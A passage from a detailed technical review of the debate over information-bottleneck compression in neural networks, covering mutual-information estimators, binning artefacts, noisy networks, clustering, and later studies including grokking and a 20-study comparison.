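Added noise has a further drawback: the measure no longer ignores invertible changes, so it can't put different networks on a common scale. Consider a linear network with one hidden unit, which multiplies the input by w₁ and then by w₂. If the input and the imaginary noise both have variance 1, the hidden unit has

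I(X;T) = ½ log₂(1 + w₁²)

bits of information about the input. (The paper prints this formula without the ½, which rescales the axis but cannot turn a rise into a fall.) Now compare three networks whose weights multiply to 1:

| w₁ | w₂ | Output | Information in the hidden unit (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10 | x | 0.007 |
| 1 | 1 | x | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | x | 3.3 |

The networks give the same answer to every input, so they generalise equally well, but their measured information differs by a factor of more than 400. Anyone who claims that low information about the input explains good generalisation has to explain why the size of w₁ should matter here. It might matter if the hidden units really were noisy, because a larger signal would survive the noise better. Saxe and colleagues say it is unclear whether robustness to this kind of noise influences generalisation in ordinary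 networks, which don't have it.

### Generalisation with and without compression

Compression could also have causes other than saturation. Units in a layer could become copies of one another, or the layer could stop responding to useless directions in the input. Neither can happen in a network with one input and one hidden unit, so Saxe and colleagues looked for these effects in deep linear networks, whose units output their weighted sums unchanged and so never saturate. These networks can represent only linear functions, but they still learn in a complicated way and can overfit.

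A linear teacher network produced the data by multiplying 100 Gaussian inputs by fixed random weights and adding noise as strong as the signal. A student network with 100 hidden units learned from these examples. The activations are Gaussian, so an exact formula gives the mutual information once one assumes some noise for the analysis. Another formula gives the exact error on new data, so neither quantity has to be estimated.

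The student generalised well without compressing the input, as its information about the input rose throughout training. A deeper network with five hidden layers of 50 units did not compress either. In another experiment, the student overfitted badly. Its information about the input behaved much as before, but it lost information about the labels as it overfitted.

Saxe and colleagues attribute the overfitting to having as many training examples as inputs, which earlier theory identifies as the worst case for linear networks. But the paper also gives 100 examples for the successful student, so the stated settings do not explain why only one of them overfitted. One of the numbers is probably a mistake. The discrepancy does not affect the finding that neither network compressed.

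They then returned to tanh networks and the 2017 task, but trained on only 30% of the patterns. These networks overfitted modestly and still compressed substantially. Together with the earlier results, this fills all four combinations:

| | Generalised well | Overfitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compressed | Tanh, in the replication of the 2017 experiment | Tanh, trained on 30% of the patterns |
| Did not compress | ReLU on the 2017 task; first linear student | Second linear student |

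Compression was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation in these experiments. The table does not rule out a weaker link, in which compression makes good generalisation somewhat more likely. Testing for that would require a correlation across many networks, and the table has only one or two examples per cell. But the 2017 paper suggested that compression is largely responsible for the absence of overfitting, and networks that avoid overfitting without compressing are direct evidence against that.

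The ReLU result depends on the estimators used, and another estimator may find compression that these missed. Whether or not one does, the claim that compression causes generalisation has a problem. If "compression" means a fall in the true mutual information, it hardly ever happens in a deterministic tanh network and can't explain why such networks generalise. If it means a fall in the mutual information measured after binning or adding noise, it depends on the bin size or noise level, and the claim needs an argument for why that particular choice is relevant to performance.

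The linear experiments were limited to inputs that all had the same variance and a teacher whose weights were independent of one another, so no direction in the input was special. In real data, the directions that vary most may also matter most for the task. Saxe and colleagues did not investigate whether linear networks would compress in that case.

### Training without gradient noise

The 2017 explanation of compression depends on the noise of stochastic gradient descent. Full-batch training removes that noise, leaving the starting weights as the only random part of the procedure.

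Saxe and colleagues trained tanh and ReLU networks with both full-batch gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent, using a single example per step for the latter. The information planes looked much the same with and without noise. The tanh networks compressed robustly under both procedures, while the ReLU networks did not compress under either. A linear network also behaved similarly under both. Gradient noise was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for compression in these networks.

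Near epoch 350, the variation of the gradients overtook their average at about the same time as the input information began to fall. Saxe and colleagues found the same crossover without compression in ReLU networks, both on the 2017 task and on MNIST. They found it even in a linear network with one input, one hidden unit and one output, where compression is impossible as long as the first weight grows.

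In the tiny network, the weights start out too small, so nearly all examples push them in the same direction and the average gradient is large. Near the minimum of the error, the average gradient approaches zero, but the gradients for individual examples still point in different directions, because some examples would have a lower error if the weight were slightly larger and others if it were slightly smaller. Earlier work on stochastic gradient descent had described two such phases without connecting them to compression.

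Saxe and colleagues also objected that highly random weights need not mean high uncertainty about the input, and the results on true mutual information provide an extreme example. Suppose diffusion spreads the weights of a tanh network as widely as the training error allows. Weights spread over a continuous range have zero probability of landing on the exceptional values that give two different inputs the same representation. For a finite set of inputs, each network drawn from this distribution then has H(X|T) = 0, the lowest possible uncertainty about the input, even though the entropy of the weights is at its maximum.

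With binned activations, diffusion could raise or lower the information. Weights that wander at random tend to grow, and in the one-neuron table a growing weight lowers the information for tanh once the weight passes about 1, but always raises it for ReLU. Noise may well contribute to compression in some networks by enlarging their weights, though ordinary gradient descent enlarges them too.

Full-batch training is slow and rarely used, but it can test whether noise is essential for generalisation in larger networks, whatever its effect on information. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) ran this test in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, using ResNet-18, a standard image network, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They used all 50,000 training images in each step and reached 95.68% accuracy on validation images, comparable to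 a strong baseline trained with small batches. That run still altered the images at random during training. When they removed this randomness too, accuracy stayed above 95%.

Standard full-batch training generalised poorly, so Geiping and colleagues had to train for more steps, limit the size of the gradients and add explicit penalties that imitate a known side effect of small batches. Gradient noise may therefore help in ordinary training, but other methods can replace it. These results count against the idea that deep learning works because of random diffusion. They have no bearing on whether ResNet-18 compresses, because the experiments concern accuracy, not information.

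### Discarding only what is irrelevant

These results seem to clash with common sense, because a network that generalises well must learn to ignore any pure noise in its input, and ignoring something sounds like compression. To examine this, Saxe and colleagues gave a linear teacher 100 inputs but set the weights of 70 to zero, so that only 30 influenced the label. They trained a linear student on this task in batches of five examples and calculated its information about the two groups of inputs separately.

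Information about the 30 relevant inputs rose strongly, while information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell. The gain outweighed the loss, so information about the whole input showed no compression phase. An information plane plots only this total, so it would not show that the network had discarded anything.

The timing also differs from the 2017 account. The irrelevant information fell while the network was still learning the relevant information, with no separate second phase. This supports the older, more modest idea behind the bottleneck, that a good representation favours what matters for the task, but not the claim that a long period of forgetting follows once the labels have been learned.

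A fall in irrelevant information is also less simple than it looks. Suppose a single hidden unit adds a relevant input with weight a to an irrelevant one with weight b, and both inputs have variance 1. With imaginary noise of variance 1, the ordinary mutual information between the unit and the irrelevant input is

½ log₂(1 + b²/(a² + 1))

If b stays at 1 while a grows from 0 to 3, this falls from 0.5 bits to 0.07 bits. The unit responds to the irrelevant input as strongly as before, but the relevant signal now masks that response. A layer with many units can separate the two signals more easily, so this may not be what happened in the experiment. But a fall in such a measure does not by itself show that the network has learned to ignore anything.

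### How far the authors took their conclusions

The wording became more careful between 2018 and 2019. The 2018 version says that functions such as ReLU, which saturate on one side, "do not compress in general". The 2019 version says they "do not always compress" and limits the finding about ReLU to standard training procedures. Both versions restrict the conclusion about gradient noise to the cases studied.

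The 2019 version adds that more accurate estimators would not resolve the matter. An estimator approximates a quantity from a limited number of samples, but the choice of bins or noise determines which quantity that is. In the linear networks, for example, the information is calculated with an exact formula, so there is no estimation error, yet the result still depends on how much noise one assumes.

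Saxe and colleagues accept that binned information could be a useful measure with some connection to generalisation, even if it is a poor guide to the true mutual information. But they found cases where binned information and generalisation clearly diverge. They compare it to the sharpness of the minimum that a network settles in, which correlates with poor generalisation in some settings, although theorists have shown that networks in sharp minima can generalise well.

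They also separated the bottleneck principle from the 2017 theory about how ordinary networks learn. They doubted that the principle would explain the success of standard deterministic networks, but thought it could lead to new training methods that explicitly reward compression in networks whose activations are noisy or take only a few discrete values.

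## Later estimators that found compression again, and the original authors' reply

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby answered Saxe and colleagues before the 2018 paper appeared. In 2017 they posted a response titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together" on OpenReview, the website where ICLR reviews submissions in public. According to Lorenzen and colleagues, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby wrote that "The authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and gave an example of a ReLU network that went through both phases. This objection led Saxe and colleagues to add their kernel and nearest-neighbour estimators.

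Shwartz-Ziv's doctoral thesis under Tishby, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), makes the technical argument behind the reply easier to judge. The size of ReLU activations varies widely between layers and over training, but Saxe and colleagues used the same range of bins and noise level throughout. Citing later work by Chelombiev and colleagues, Shwartz-Ziv argues that this measurement mixes changes in the representation with changes in its scale. On this view, growing activations may have hidden compression in the ReLU networks.

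### The same activations in two sets of bins

A small example shows that this can happen. Suppose a single ReLU unit receives eight equally likely inputs, and we record its activations twice:

- Early in training: 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.7, 2
- Late in training: 0, 1, 2, 3, 3.5, 5, 7, 16

Four equal bins can cover either a fixed range, from 0 to the whole run's largest activation of 16, or the range that the unit occupies at the time.

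| Method | Early (bits) | Late (bits) | Apparent change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four bins over the fixed range | 0 | 1.30 | Information rises |
| Four bins over the current range | 2 | 1.30 | Information falls |
| Exact activations | 3 | 3 | None |

With the fixed range, each bin is 4 wide, so all eight early activations fall in the first bin. With the current range, the early bins are 0.5 wide and each holds two activations. The two ranges are the same for the late activations, so under both methods the four bins hold 5, 2, 0 and 1 of them. The network therefore appears to gain information under the fixed range and to compress under the current range, although all eight inputs remain distinguishable throughout.

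Adaptive bins have the advantage that rescaling a layer's activations doesn't change the result. If every activation becomes ten times larger, so do the bins. It makes sense for the result to stay the same, because a ReLU network can undo such a change by dividing the next layer's weights by ten. The three linear networks that computed the same function with different hidden weights would also get equal scores.

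But adaptive bins are sensitive to outliers. If the largest late activation were 8 instead of 16, with the other seven unchanged, the current-range estimate would be 1.91 bits instead of 1.30. Most of the "compression" in the table comes from one input whose activation moved far from the rest, so "forgetting" seems a poor description of it.

In *Adaptive estimators show information compression in deep neural networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) used similar adaptive methods, adjusting the measurement to each layer and epoch, and compared networks with different activation functions. As Shwartz-Ziv describes their results, some networks with non-saturating functions compressed and others did not. The starting weights affected whether compression happened and whether it came early or late in training. L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty on the squared weights to the loss,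 produced strong compression.

This is good evidence against the claim that compression requires a saturating activation function. It is much weaker evidence for the 2017 theory, which held that stochastic gradient descent itself causes compression. If two networks with the same training procedure can differ in whether they compress, the procedure alone doesn't explain it. The effect of L2 regularisation also matters, because the 2017 compression was surprising precisely because those networks were trained without it.

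Elad and colleagues got a similar result with a different estimator, called MINE. It trains a second network to distinguish real pairs of inputs and activations from shuffled ones, and the better this network does, the higher the estimated mutual information. According to Shwartz-Ziv, ReLU networks trained on MNIST did not compress under the ordinary loss but did compress with weight decay, which keeps weights small.

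Chelombiev and colleagues also found that networks with more compression in the last layer generalised better. The four-way comparison by Saxe and colleagues could not test for this sort of correlation. However, the 2017 claim was about every hidden layer, and the last layer is a special case. A confident classifier gives nearly the same output to all images of a class, so accuracy and compression should rise together in that layer even if neither causes the other.

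### Sorting activations by hashing

Noshad, Zeng and Hero (2018), in *Scalable Mutual Information Estimation using Dependence Graphs*, took up the dispute directly. Their estimator, EDGE, works as follows.

1. Divide every coordinate of an input by a width ε, add a random offset, and round down. This puts the input in a cell of a grid. Do the same for the activations.
2. Assign each occupied cell at random to one of a limited number of buckets. This step is the hashing, and it avoids having to store the astronomical number of empty cells in a high-dimensional grid.
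3. Count how many of the N examples fall in each input bucket i (Nᵢ), in each activation bucket j (Mⱼ), and in both together (Nᵢⱼ).
4. Calculate

Î(X;T) = Σ (Nᵢⱼ/N) log₂ [ N·Nᵢⱼ / (Nᵢ Mⱼ) ]

5. Repeat with several widths and combine the results so that their main errors cancel.

Step 4 computes ordinary binned mutual information, with bins on both variables. If four equally full input buckets each lead to a different activation bucket, the formula gives 2 bits, and if two of them lead to the same one, it gives 1.5. Step 5 improves on simple binning by combining estimates at different bucket widths to cancel error. If the error is roughly proportional to the width ε, doubling the estimate at ε and subtracting the estimate at 2ε removes it. EDGE uses more widths to cancel more error terms, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of examples.

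Noshad and colleagues report that EDGE shows compression in the ReLU network that Saxe and colleagues had studied. Shwartz-Ziv adds that they saw both phases on MNIST, in fully connected networks and in convolutional ones, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Of the later studies, theirs most directly supports the OpenReview reply, because it used a different estimator on the disputed network and got the opposite result.

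This result may not show that the earlier estimates were wrong. Noshad and colleagues proved that the error of EDGE shrinks at the best possible rate as examples accumulate, but the proof needs assumptions that a deterministic network may not satisfy. One is that the joint distribution of the two variables has a bounded density relative to the distribution they would have if they were independent. This density is unbounded whenever the true mutual information is infinite. It is bounded for a finite list of inputs, but then a perfect estimate would stay constant during training for any layer that keeps the inputs distinct.

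Their own simulations support this. They added uniform noise to a two-dimensional Gaussian variable, estimated the information between the original and the noisy copy, and found that the error fell more slowly with sample size when there was less noise. A deterministic network has no noise. So where EDGE shows information falling in an invertible layer, the fall must reflect how the activations are arranged relative to the widths used, and greater accuracy cannot be the reason for preferring EDGE.

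### Large convolutional networks

Counting cells does not work for networks that classify full-size photographs. In *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?*, Darlow and Storkey (2020) instead trained a separate model to reconstruct the image from a layer's activations. Their ResNets, which are convolutional networks with residual connections, were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

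The method starts from I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T). Nobody knows H(X|T) for photographs, but one can train a decoder q(x|t) that assigns a probability to each possible image given the activations. The average of −log₂ q(x|t) is the number of bits needed to specify the image using the decoder's predictions. It can't be smaller than H(X|T), so

I(X;T) ≥ H(X) − average of [−log₂ q(x|t)]

H(X) is also unknown, but it stays constant during training, so the bound changes only when the decoder gets better or worse at reconstructing X.

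Shwartz-Ziv reports that Darlow and Storkey found a short rise followed by a longer decline in both ResNet classifiers and autoencoders (networks trained to reproduce their input). They also used the decoder to generate images from the activations. At maximum compression, these images varied more but kept the features relevant to their class. Nash and colleagues had earlier used a similar method to find compression in a convolutional ReLU network trained on MNIST.

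This seems to me the most persuasive evidence for the two-phase picture, because it says what the network discards.

A person can inspect the loss of detail in the generated images, and the method doesn't require choosing a bin width. But the method gives only a lower bound, which can fall while the true value stays the same. The activations may still contain information about a photograph's background in a form that this decoder can't read. A falling bound shows that the image has become harder to recover, which may well matter more to later layers than whether it can be recovered in principle.

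Shwartz-Ziv's thesis includes an experiment with a large convolutional network, from a 2019 manuscript he wrote with Amichai Painsky and Tishby. They trained ResNet-32, which uses ReLU, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Because of the network's size, they tracked a theoretical upper bound on mutual information instead of estimating it directly. The bound fell during the diffusion phase in most of the 32 layers.

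The bound splits the weights into two parts: their values at the end of the drift phase, and the random movement since then. It treats the first part as a signal and the second as noise. For a single direction, the information passed to the next layer is then at most

½ log₂(1 + A/λ)

where A is the strength of the signal and λ that of the accumulated movement. If A is 1 and λ grows from 0.1 to 10, the bound drops from 1.73 bits to 0.07. The argument makes no use of the activation function's shape, so Shwartz-Ziv and his co-authors concluded that diffusion causes compression with ReLU as well as with tanh.

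The movement of the weights does not act as noise in the network, because once the weights have moved they are fixed numbers, and the movement's contribution to the next layer is as exact a function of the input as the rest. The first step of the proof assumes that the next layer depends on the current activations only through the old weights. This is false for the actual weights, and the data processing inequality then gives the opposite order. The bound makes sense for an observer who knows the old weights but not how they have changed. It also falls whenever λ grows relative to A, so its decline in ResNet-32 mainly shows that the weights kept moving.

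The same manuscript has a better test of the link with gradient noise than the single coincidence near epoch 350. The authors varied the batch size in tanh networks trained on MNIST and recorded when noise overtook the average gradient and when binned information began to fall. The two times shifted together, roughly linearly. But batch size also changes how quickly a network fits its training data, so both times could simply follow the end of fitting. Moreover, full-batch tanh networks compress without any such noise.

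### Networks with computable entropies

Another way to settle an argument about estimators is to study networks that need little estimation. In *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks*, Gabrié and colleagues (2018) used methods from statistical physics to derive entropy formulas for networks with noisy layers, where mutual information is finite. Physicists can derive such formulas for some random systems that have too many interacting parts to list every state, and the formulas become accurate as the system grows.

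The formulas require the weight matrices to be independent of each other and drawn from distributions with no preferred directions. Ordinary training destroys both properties, so the researchers restricted how the weights could change to preserve them, and trained the networks on artificial data. The derivation is heuristic, though the formulas have been proved for certain two-layer networks.

According to Shwartz-Ziv, they concluded that compression and generalisation may not be linked. Poor estimation from samples can't explain that result, though the restricted weights might.

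Shwartz-Ziv and Alex Alemi, who had welcomed the theory in 2017, took a related approach using infinitely wide networks. For a certain type of training, the outputs of these networks follow a Gaussian distribution over the random starting weights, so many information quantities have exact formulas or computable bounds. Shwartz-Ziv writes that compression of the input contributed to generalisation in these models, but Lorenzen and colleagues list the study among those that observed no compression phase. Both statements can be true, because a representation can contain little information about the input without ever having gone through a period of losing it.

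The thesis also offers a new version of the argument that compression helps. With m training examples and probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between training and true loss satisfies

gap² ≤ (2^I(X;T) + log(2/δ)) / 2m

Once the first term dominates, reducing I(X;T) by one bit therefore tightens the bound as much as doubling the training set. The theorem is about large, high-dimensional problems, but the 2017 task can illustrate the size of the bound. With 3,482 examples and I(X;T) at 6 bits, the gap is at most about 0.10. At 12 bits, the value for exact tanh activations, the bound rises to about 0.77, which guarantees very little. To use the smaller number, one would have to show that the network relies only on the binned activations.

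Shwartz-Ziv mentions another difficulty. Because the network learns its representation from the same examples that the bound counts, it could overfit considerably. He believes the diffusion phase prevents this. Invertible networks generalise well without losing input information, and he suggests that their hidden layers separate relevant from irrelevant features and leave the final step to discard the irrelevant ones. That is plausible, but it gives up the idea that every hidden layer has to compress.

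By the end of the thesis, he leaves the question of generalisation fairly open. He calls the results of later studies mixed and asks whether bad estimators or loose bounds are to blame.

### Grokking and double descent

In *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, De Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025) connect the two-phase picture to grokking and double descent. In grokking, a network fits its training examples perfectly but fails on new ones for a long time, then suddenly gets them right. In double descent, the error on new examples falls, rises, and falls again as networks get larger or, as in this study, as training continues. De Mello Koch and Ghosh propose that all three phenomena reflect quick curve-fitting followed by slow compression.

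They trained a small two-layer transformer on two tasks. One was division modulo 96, a form of clock arithmetic. The other was combining pairs of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects, which gives a full table of 14,400 entries. They trained for a million steps without weight decay.

| | Division modulo 96 | Rearrangements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of examples used for training | 40% | 50% |
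| Input information starts to fall | Between 1,000 and 10,000 steps | Around 100,000 steps |
| Input information stops falling | Around 100,000 steps | Past the midpoint between 100,000 and a million |

In both tasks, the first moment roughly matched the start of generalisation and of the second descent. In the division task, the second came when test accuracy reached its maximum. The turning point came at about the same time in both layers. De Mello Koch and Ghosh conclude that input information can be used to measure a network's progress towards generalisation.

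The agreement among the three phenomena is less impressive than it appears, because two of them are almost bound to agree. Test accuracy shows the grokking and test error shows the double descent in the same run, and error on new examples normally falls when accuracy on them rises. That leaves a match between test performance and the information estimate, in one architecture on two tasks.

The estimate is hard to assess because the paper doesn't name an estimator. If Nikolaou and colleagues' result extends to this model, the true information about the 7,200 training pairs in the second task stays at 12.8 bits throughout. The measured fall would then depend on binning or noise, and the eight activations above show how much that choice can matter. The paper, which De Mello Koch and Ghosh published in *Physical Review E* in August 2025, cites the 2015 and 2017 work but none of the studies that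 disputed it.

Grokking also differs from the original theory in its timing. The 2017 networks had largely learned to generalise before compression began, whereas in grokking generalisation comes after fitting.

The case for a slow second phase in grokking doesn't depend on mutual information. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a different linear function in each. De Mello Koch and Ghosh cite earlier work in which the number of regions near the training examples kept falling long after the training loss had levelled off, leaving a smoother function around those examples. Researchers can count these regions without choosing bins. But a smoother function can still map every input to a different activation, so a falling count is evidence of simplification but only weak evidence that the network has lost information.

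## Noisy networks and the finding that binning measures clustering

Bins, kernels and hashing all blur activations that the network uses exactly. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, added noise to the network instead. The true mutual information then changes during training, so they could look for what makes it fall.

### A network with built-in noise

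In their networks, each hidden layer computes

T_ℓ = f_ℓ(T_{ℓ−1}) + Z_ℓ

where f_ℓ is the layer's usual function and Z_ℓ is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for each unit. Only the output layer has no noise. The noise is there both in training and in use, so the next layer receives the noisy activations and never the exact ones.

I(X;T) is infinite or constant in most deterministic networks, but with noise it is finite and depends on the weights. If two inputs give activations much closer together than σ, neither an observer nor the next layer can reliably distinguish them. The data processing inequality also holds, because each layer depends on the input only through the noisy layer before it.

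This is useful only if a noisy network resembles an ordinary one. Goldfeld and colleagues trained convolutional tanh networks on MNIST at several noise levels and counted their errors on 10,000 validation images, averaging over eight random starts.

| Noise level σ | Errors |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 51 |
| 0.2 | 86 |
| 0.5 | 2,200 |

Noise of up to 0.1 made no measurable difference to accuracy. Images also produced similar activations in the noisy and noiseless networks, though less so in the two middle layers and at higher noise levels. Dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off units during training, changed performance more than small noise did, cutting the errors to 39.

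### What the estimate costs

The mutual information is a difference of two entropies:

I(X;T) = h(T) − average over x of h(T | X = x)

Here h is differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous variables. To estimate h(T), one runs many inputs through the network, records a layer's activations just before it adds its own noise, and centers a Gaussian of width σ on each. The entropy of this mixture approximates h(T). For the second term, one runs the same input many times with different noise in the earlier layers and repeats the procedure. The kernel estimator that Saxe and colleagues used also places Gaussians around activations, but they had to choose the width, whereas here the network's own noise determines it.

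The estimator is still expensive. For a layer of d units with activations between −1 and 1, the expected error from n samples is at most

(8cᵈ + d log(1 + 1/σ²)) / (4√n)

where c is a known constant. The first term grows exponentially with the number of units, and earlier work by some of the same researchers proved that no good estimator can avoid exponential growth. In their main experiment, guaranteeing an error of about 1.2 bits would have taken 4 billion samples. They used 4 million, after checking that adding more did not change the results.

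With a thousandth of the samples, the guarantee is about 32 times looser. It allows an error of about 36 bits, though the information in this task cannot exceed 12 bits. The published curves therefore rely on the stability check rather than the theorem, which covers the worst case and is probably very pessimistic here.

### Four inputs and one neuron

A single noisy tanh neuron is enough to show why the information falls. It receives four equally likely inputs: −3, −1 and 1, which have the label −1, and 3, which has the label 1. Goldfeld and colleagues trained it by gradient descent with σ = 0.01. The learned bias was about −2.3 times the weight w, which put the steep part of the tanh curve between the two classes. Before noise, the output is therefore approximately

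tanh(w(x − 2.3))

At w = 0, all four inputs give the same output, so the noisy output carries no information about which input produced it. The table shows the formula's results for three larger weights.

| Weight w | Outputs for −3, −1, 1 and 3 | Distinguishable groups | I(X;T) in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −0.990, −0.929, −0.572, 0.336 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 1 | −1.000, −0.997, −0.862, 0.604 | 3 | 1.5 |
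| 3 | −1.000, −1.000, −0.999, 0.970 | 2 | 0.8 |

As the weight grows from zero, the four noisy outputs first separate. At w = 0.5, even the closest two are about six noise widths apart. The outputs for −3 and −1 then approach the minimum of tanh and merge, which reduces the information by half a bit. Later the output for 1 joins them, leaving only the output for 3 separate. In the experiment, the information dipped near epoch 1,000, at the first merge, and again near epoch 10,000, at the second.

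The information is roughly the logarithm of the number of groups that remain distinguishable despite the noise, adjusted for unequal group sizes. Compression in this neuron means that inputs with the same label have moved close together. Without noise, the neuron would carry 2 bits at every weight in the table.

The noise level determines whether merging lowers the information. If σ is large, the three inputs with the same label are never distinguishable, so merging them loses no information. The information then only rises, as the two classes move apart. Goldfeld and colleagues saw the same effect in the 2017 network with strong noise, where the units saturated and the activations clustered but compression was very mild.

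Training can also compress activations without saturation. In an example with two leaky ReLU neurons, whose slope is ten times gentler for negative sums, training moved inputs of one class onto the gentle slope. This squeezed their activations together, and the information fell. The researchers chose the starting weights to make the effect easy to see, so the example doesn't show that it is common.

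### The 2017 task with noise

The main experiment used the 2017 data and layer widths.

| Network | σ | Test accuracy | Compression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tanh | 0.005 | 97% | Yes |
| Tanh, weights kept nearly orthonormal | 0.005 | 98% | No, apart from small early fluctuations |
| Linear | 0.01 | 89% | Yes |

In the ordinary tanh network, the fifth hidden layer has three units, so its activations can be plotted as points in a cube. Until about epoch 28, the points spread out along a curve and the information rose. Around epoch 80, they began to cluster and the information dropped, then fell further as the saturating units pushed the clusters into opposite corners.

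To test whether clustering was responsible, Goldfeld and colleagues added a second step to each weight update:

W ← W − α(WWᵀ − I)W

This pulls the rows of the weight matrix towards length 1 and right angles with one another. The weights can no longer grow freely, so most units stay out of the flat parts of the tanh curve. Tight clusters did not form, and the compression disappeared.

The linear network also compressed, even though its activation function has no flat parts. Its activations formed several clusters, and its layers narrow towards the output, which forces the data into fewer dimensions. The linear student networks of Saxe and colleagues had not compressed, so evidently some linear networks compress and others do not. Noisy ReLU networks showed almost no compression, because the activations that kept growing roughly offset those that piled up at zero.

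In the ordinary tanh network, test loss began to rise around epoch 3,200 and kept rising until the end of training, while the fourth and fifth layers were still compressing. Test loss did not rise in the orthonormal network. This is another case of good generalisation without compression, and here the mutual information is a real property of the network. The result is weaker evidence that compression does harm, because the constraint on the weights could have improved generalisation by itself. Goldfeld and colleagues conclude only that compression and generalisation may not be causally related.

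### Why binned entropy follows the clusters

In a deterministic network, the binned information about the input equals the entropy of the bins. This entropy is high when the activations are spread over many bins with a few inputs in each, and low when they form tight clusters, so that most inputs share a few bins. Bins about as wide as the noise should therefore give a curve similar to that of the mutual information in a noisy network.

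Goldfeld and colleagues checked this by calculating both quantities for their noisy networks, with bins ten times as wide as σ. The values differed but rose and fell together. The researchers concluded that the 2017 and 2018 studies of deterministic networks had measured clustering. The compression in those plots was a real change in the activations, but not a loss of mutual information.

How much clustering a plot shows depends on the bin width. The outputs of the four-input neuron, without noise, give these entropies when the bins start at −1:

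| Weight w | Bins 0.5 wide (bits) | Bins 0.01 wide (bits) | Bins 0.001 wide (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The widest bins show no compression, the middle ones show it in two steps, and the narrowest show a single late drop. Each width detects clusters of a different size, so none of these curves is the correct one. In the 2017 network, every hidden layer stayed close to 12 bits for almost all of training when the bins were 0.0001 wide, while wider bins produced rises and falls. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy point out that the last hidden layer lost entropy towards the end of training at every width shown. A finding that holds across bin widths is more convincing than a curve from just one.

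Binned entropy can also fail to detect clustering in wide layers. In the deterministic MNIST network, Goldfeld and colleagues gave each unit just two bins, for negative and positive activations, and the entropy of every layer still stayed near its maximum of 13.3 bits. The third layer has 128 units and therefore 2¹²⁸ possible combinations of bins, so 10,000 images rarely share one. But the activations did cluster during training. In the third and fourth layers, distances between images of the same digit became clearly smaller than distances between images of different digits, and most single units in the third layer lost entropy. An information plane based on the binned entropy of whole layers would not have shown these changes.

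Later theory makes the link between clustering and compression more precise. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, add a little Gaussian noise to a network's last hidden layer for the analysis and prove that

I(X;T) − I(T;Y) ≤ V / 2σ²

The left side is the information about the input that does not help predict the label. V is the within-class variance, the average squared distance between an activation and the mean for its class, after rescaling so that the largest activation has length 1. The bound is in nats, which are 1.44 bits each. With σ = 0.1, reducing V from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the bound from 7.2 bits to 0.72.

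Sakamoto and Sato also bound the error rate on new data in terms of V, so tight clusters can help generalisation if examples outside the training set fall into them too. They relate V to neural collapse, in which the activations of training examples converge on the mean for their class. Depending on the strength of weight decay, this can happen long after the network has fitted its labels, which would explain a late compression phase. Collapse under weight decay doesn't directly explain the 2017 result, because those networks were trained without it.

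### Shrinking and clustering

Activations can also end up in the same bins because the range of the whole layer's activations shrinks. Basirat, Geiger and Roth (2021), in *A Geometric Perspective on Information Plane Analysis*, separated this effect from clustering in a ReLU network trained on MNIST. One of its layers had only two units, so they could plot its activations. They used bins of fixed width 0.5, which respond to the absolute size of the cloud of activations, and bins a tenth as wide as the current range, which respond to clustering within the cloud.

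With weight decay, the cloud shrank from about 47 by 69 to about 7 by 7 during training, and the fixed bins showed compression. Without weight decay, it grew from about 45 by 36 to about 88 by 116, and the bins showed no compression. Test accuracy was 96.62% with weight decay and 96.42% without, so performance was almost the same with or without measured compression. When Basirat and colleagues made the weight decay far too strong, all the activations landed in a single bin, which is the greatest compression possible, and accuracy was about 11%, little better than guessing.

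### Twenty studies compared

Geiger examined how 20 studies estimated mutual information. His table records whether each study found compression and whether its authors argued for or against a causal link between compression and generalisation. Cross-tabulating the entries gives the following counts.

| Compression | For a causal link | Against | Both | No claim | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
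| Observed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Inconsistent | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Not observed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 2 | 6 | 1 | 11 | 20 |

Of the six studies that consistently observed compression, only the 2017 paper by Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed that it causes generalisation. The other paper supporting this claim, by Cheng and colleagues, found inconsistent compression and based the claim on the final softmax layer, which turns activations into class probabilities. Geiger, too, attributes a correlation in that layer to the network's growing confidence.

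These counts can't settle the question because the studies used different networks and at least eight kinds of estimator. Geiger argues that information planes from different estimators are not comparable, even though their axes have the same labels. Two studies that seem to contradict each other may both be correct about what they measured.

He does find that most of the estimators respond to geometry. Kernel and nearest-neighbour estimates depend on distances between activations, and hashing starts with bins. One of the 20 studies, by Kirsch and colleagues, comes close to testing this directly. They trained noisy ResNets with penalties that encouraged small or clustered activations. The networks had a separate compression phase when the penalty was mild, but compression seemed to be absent without any penalty.

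Geiger's claim is more cautious than that of Goldfeld and colleagues, who identify clustering as the phenomenon that matters. He says that compression on the information plane is often compatible with geometric compression, which may be clustering or shrinking. He leaves open whether this covers the decoder-based bound of Darlow and Storkey. (Geiger lists their training data as CINIC-10, a collection of small images, and not full-size ImageNet photographs.)

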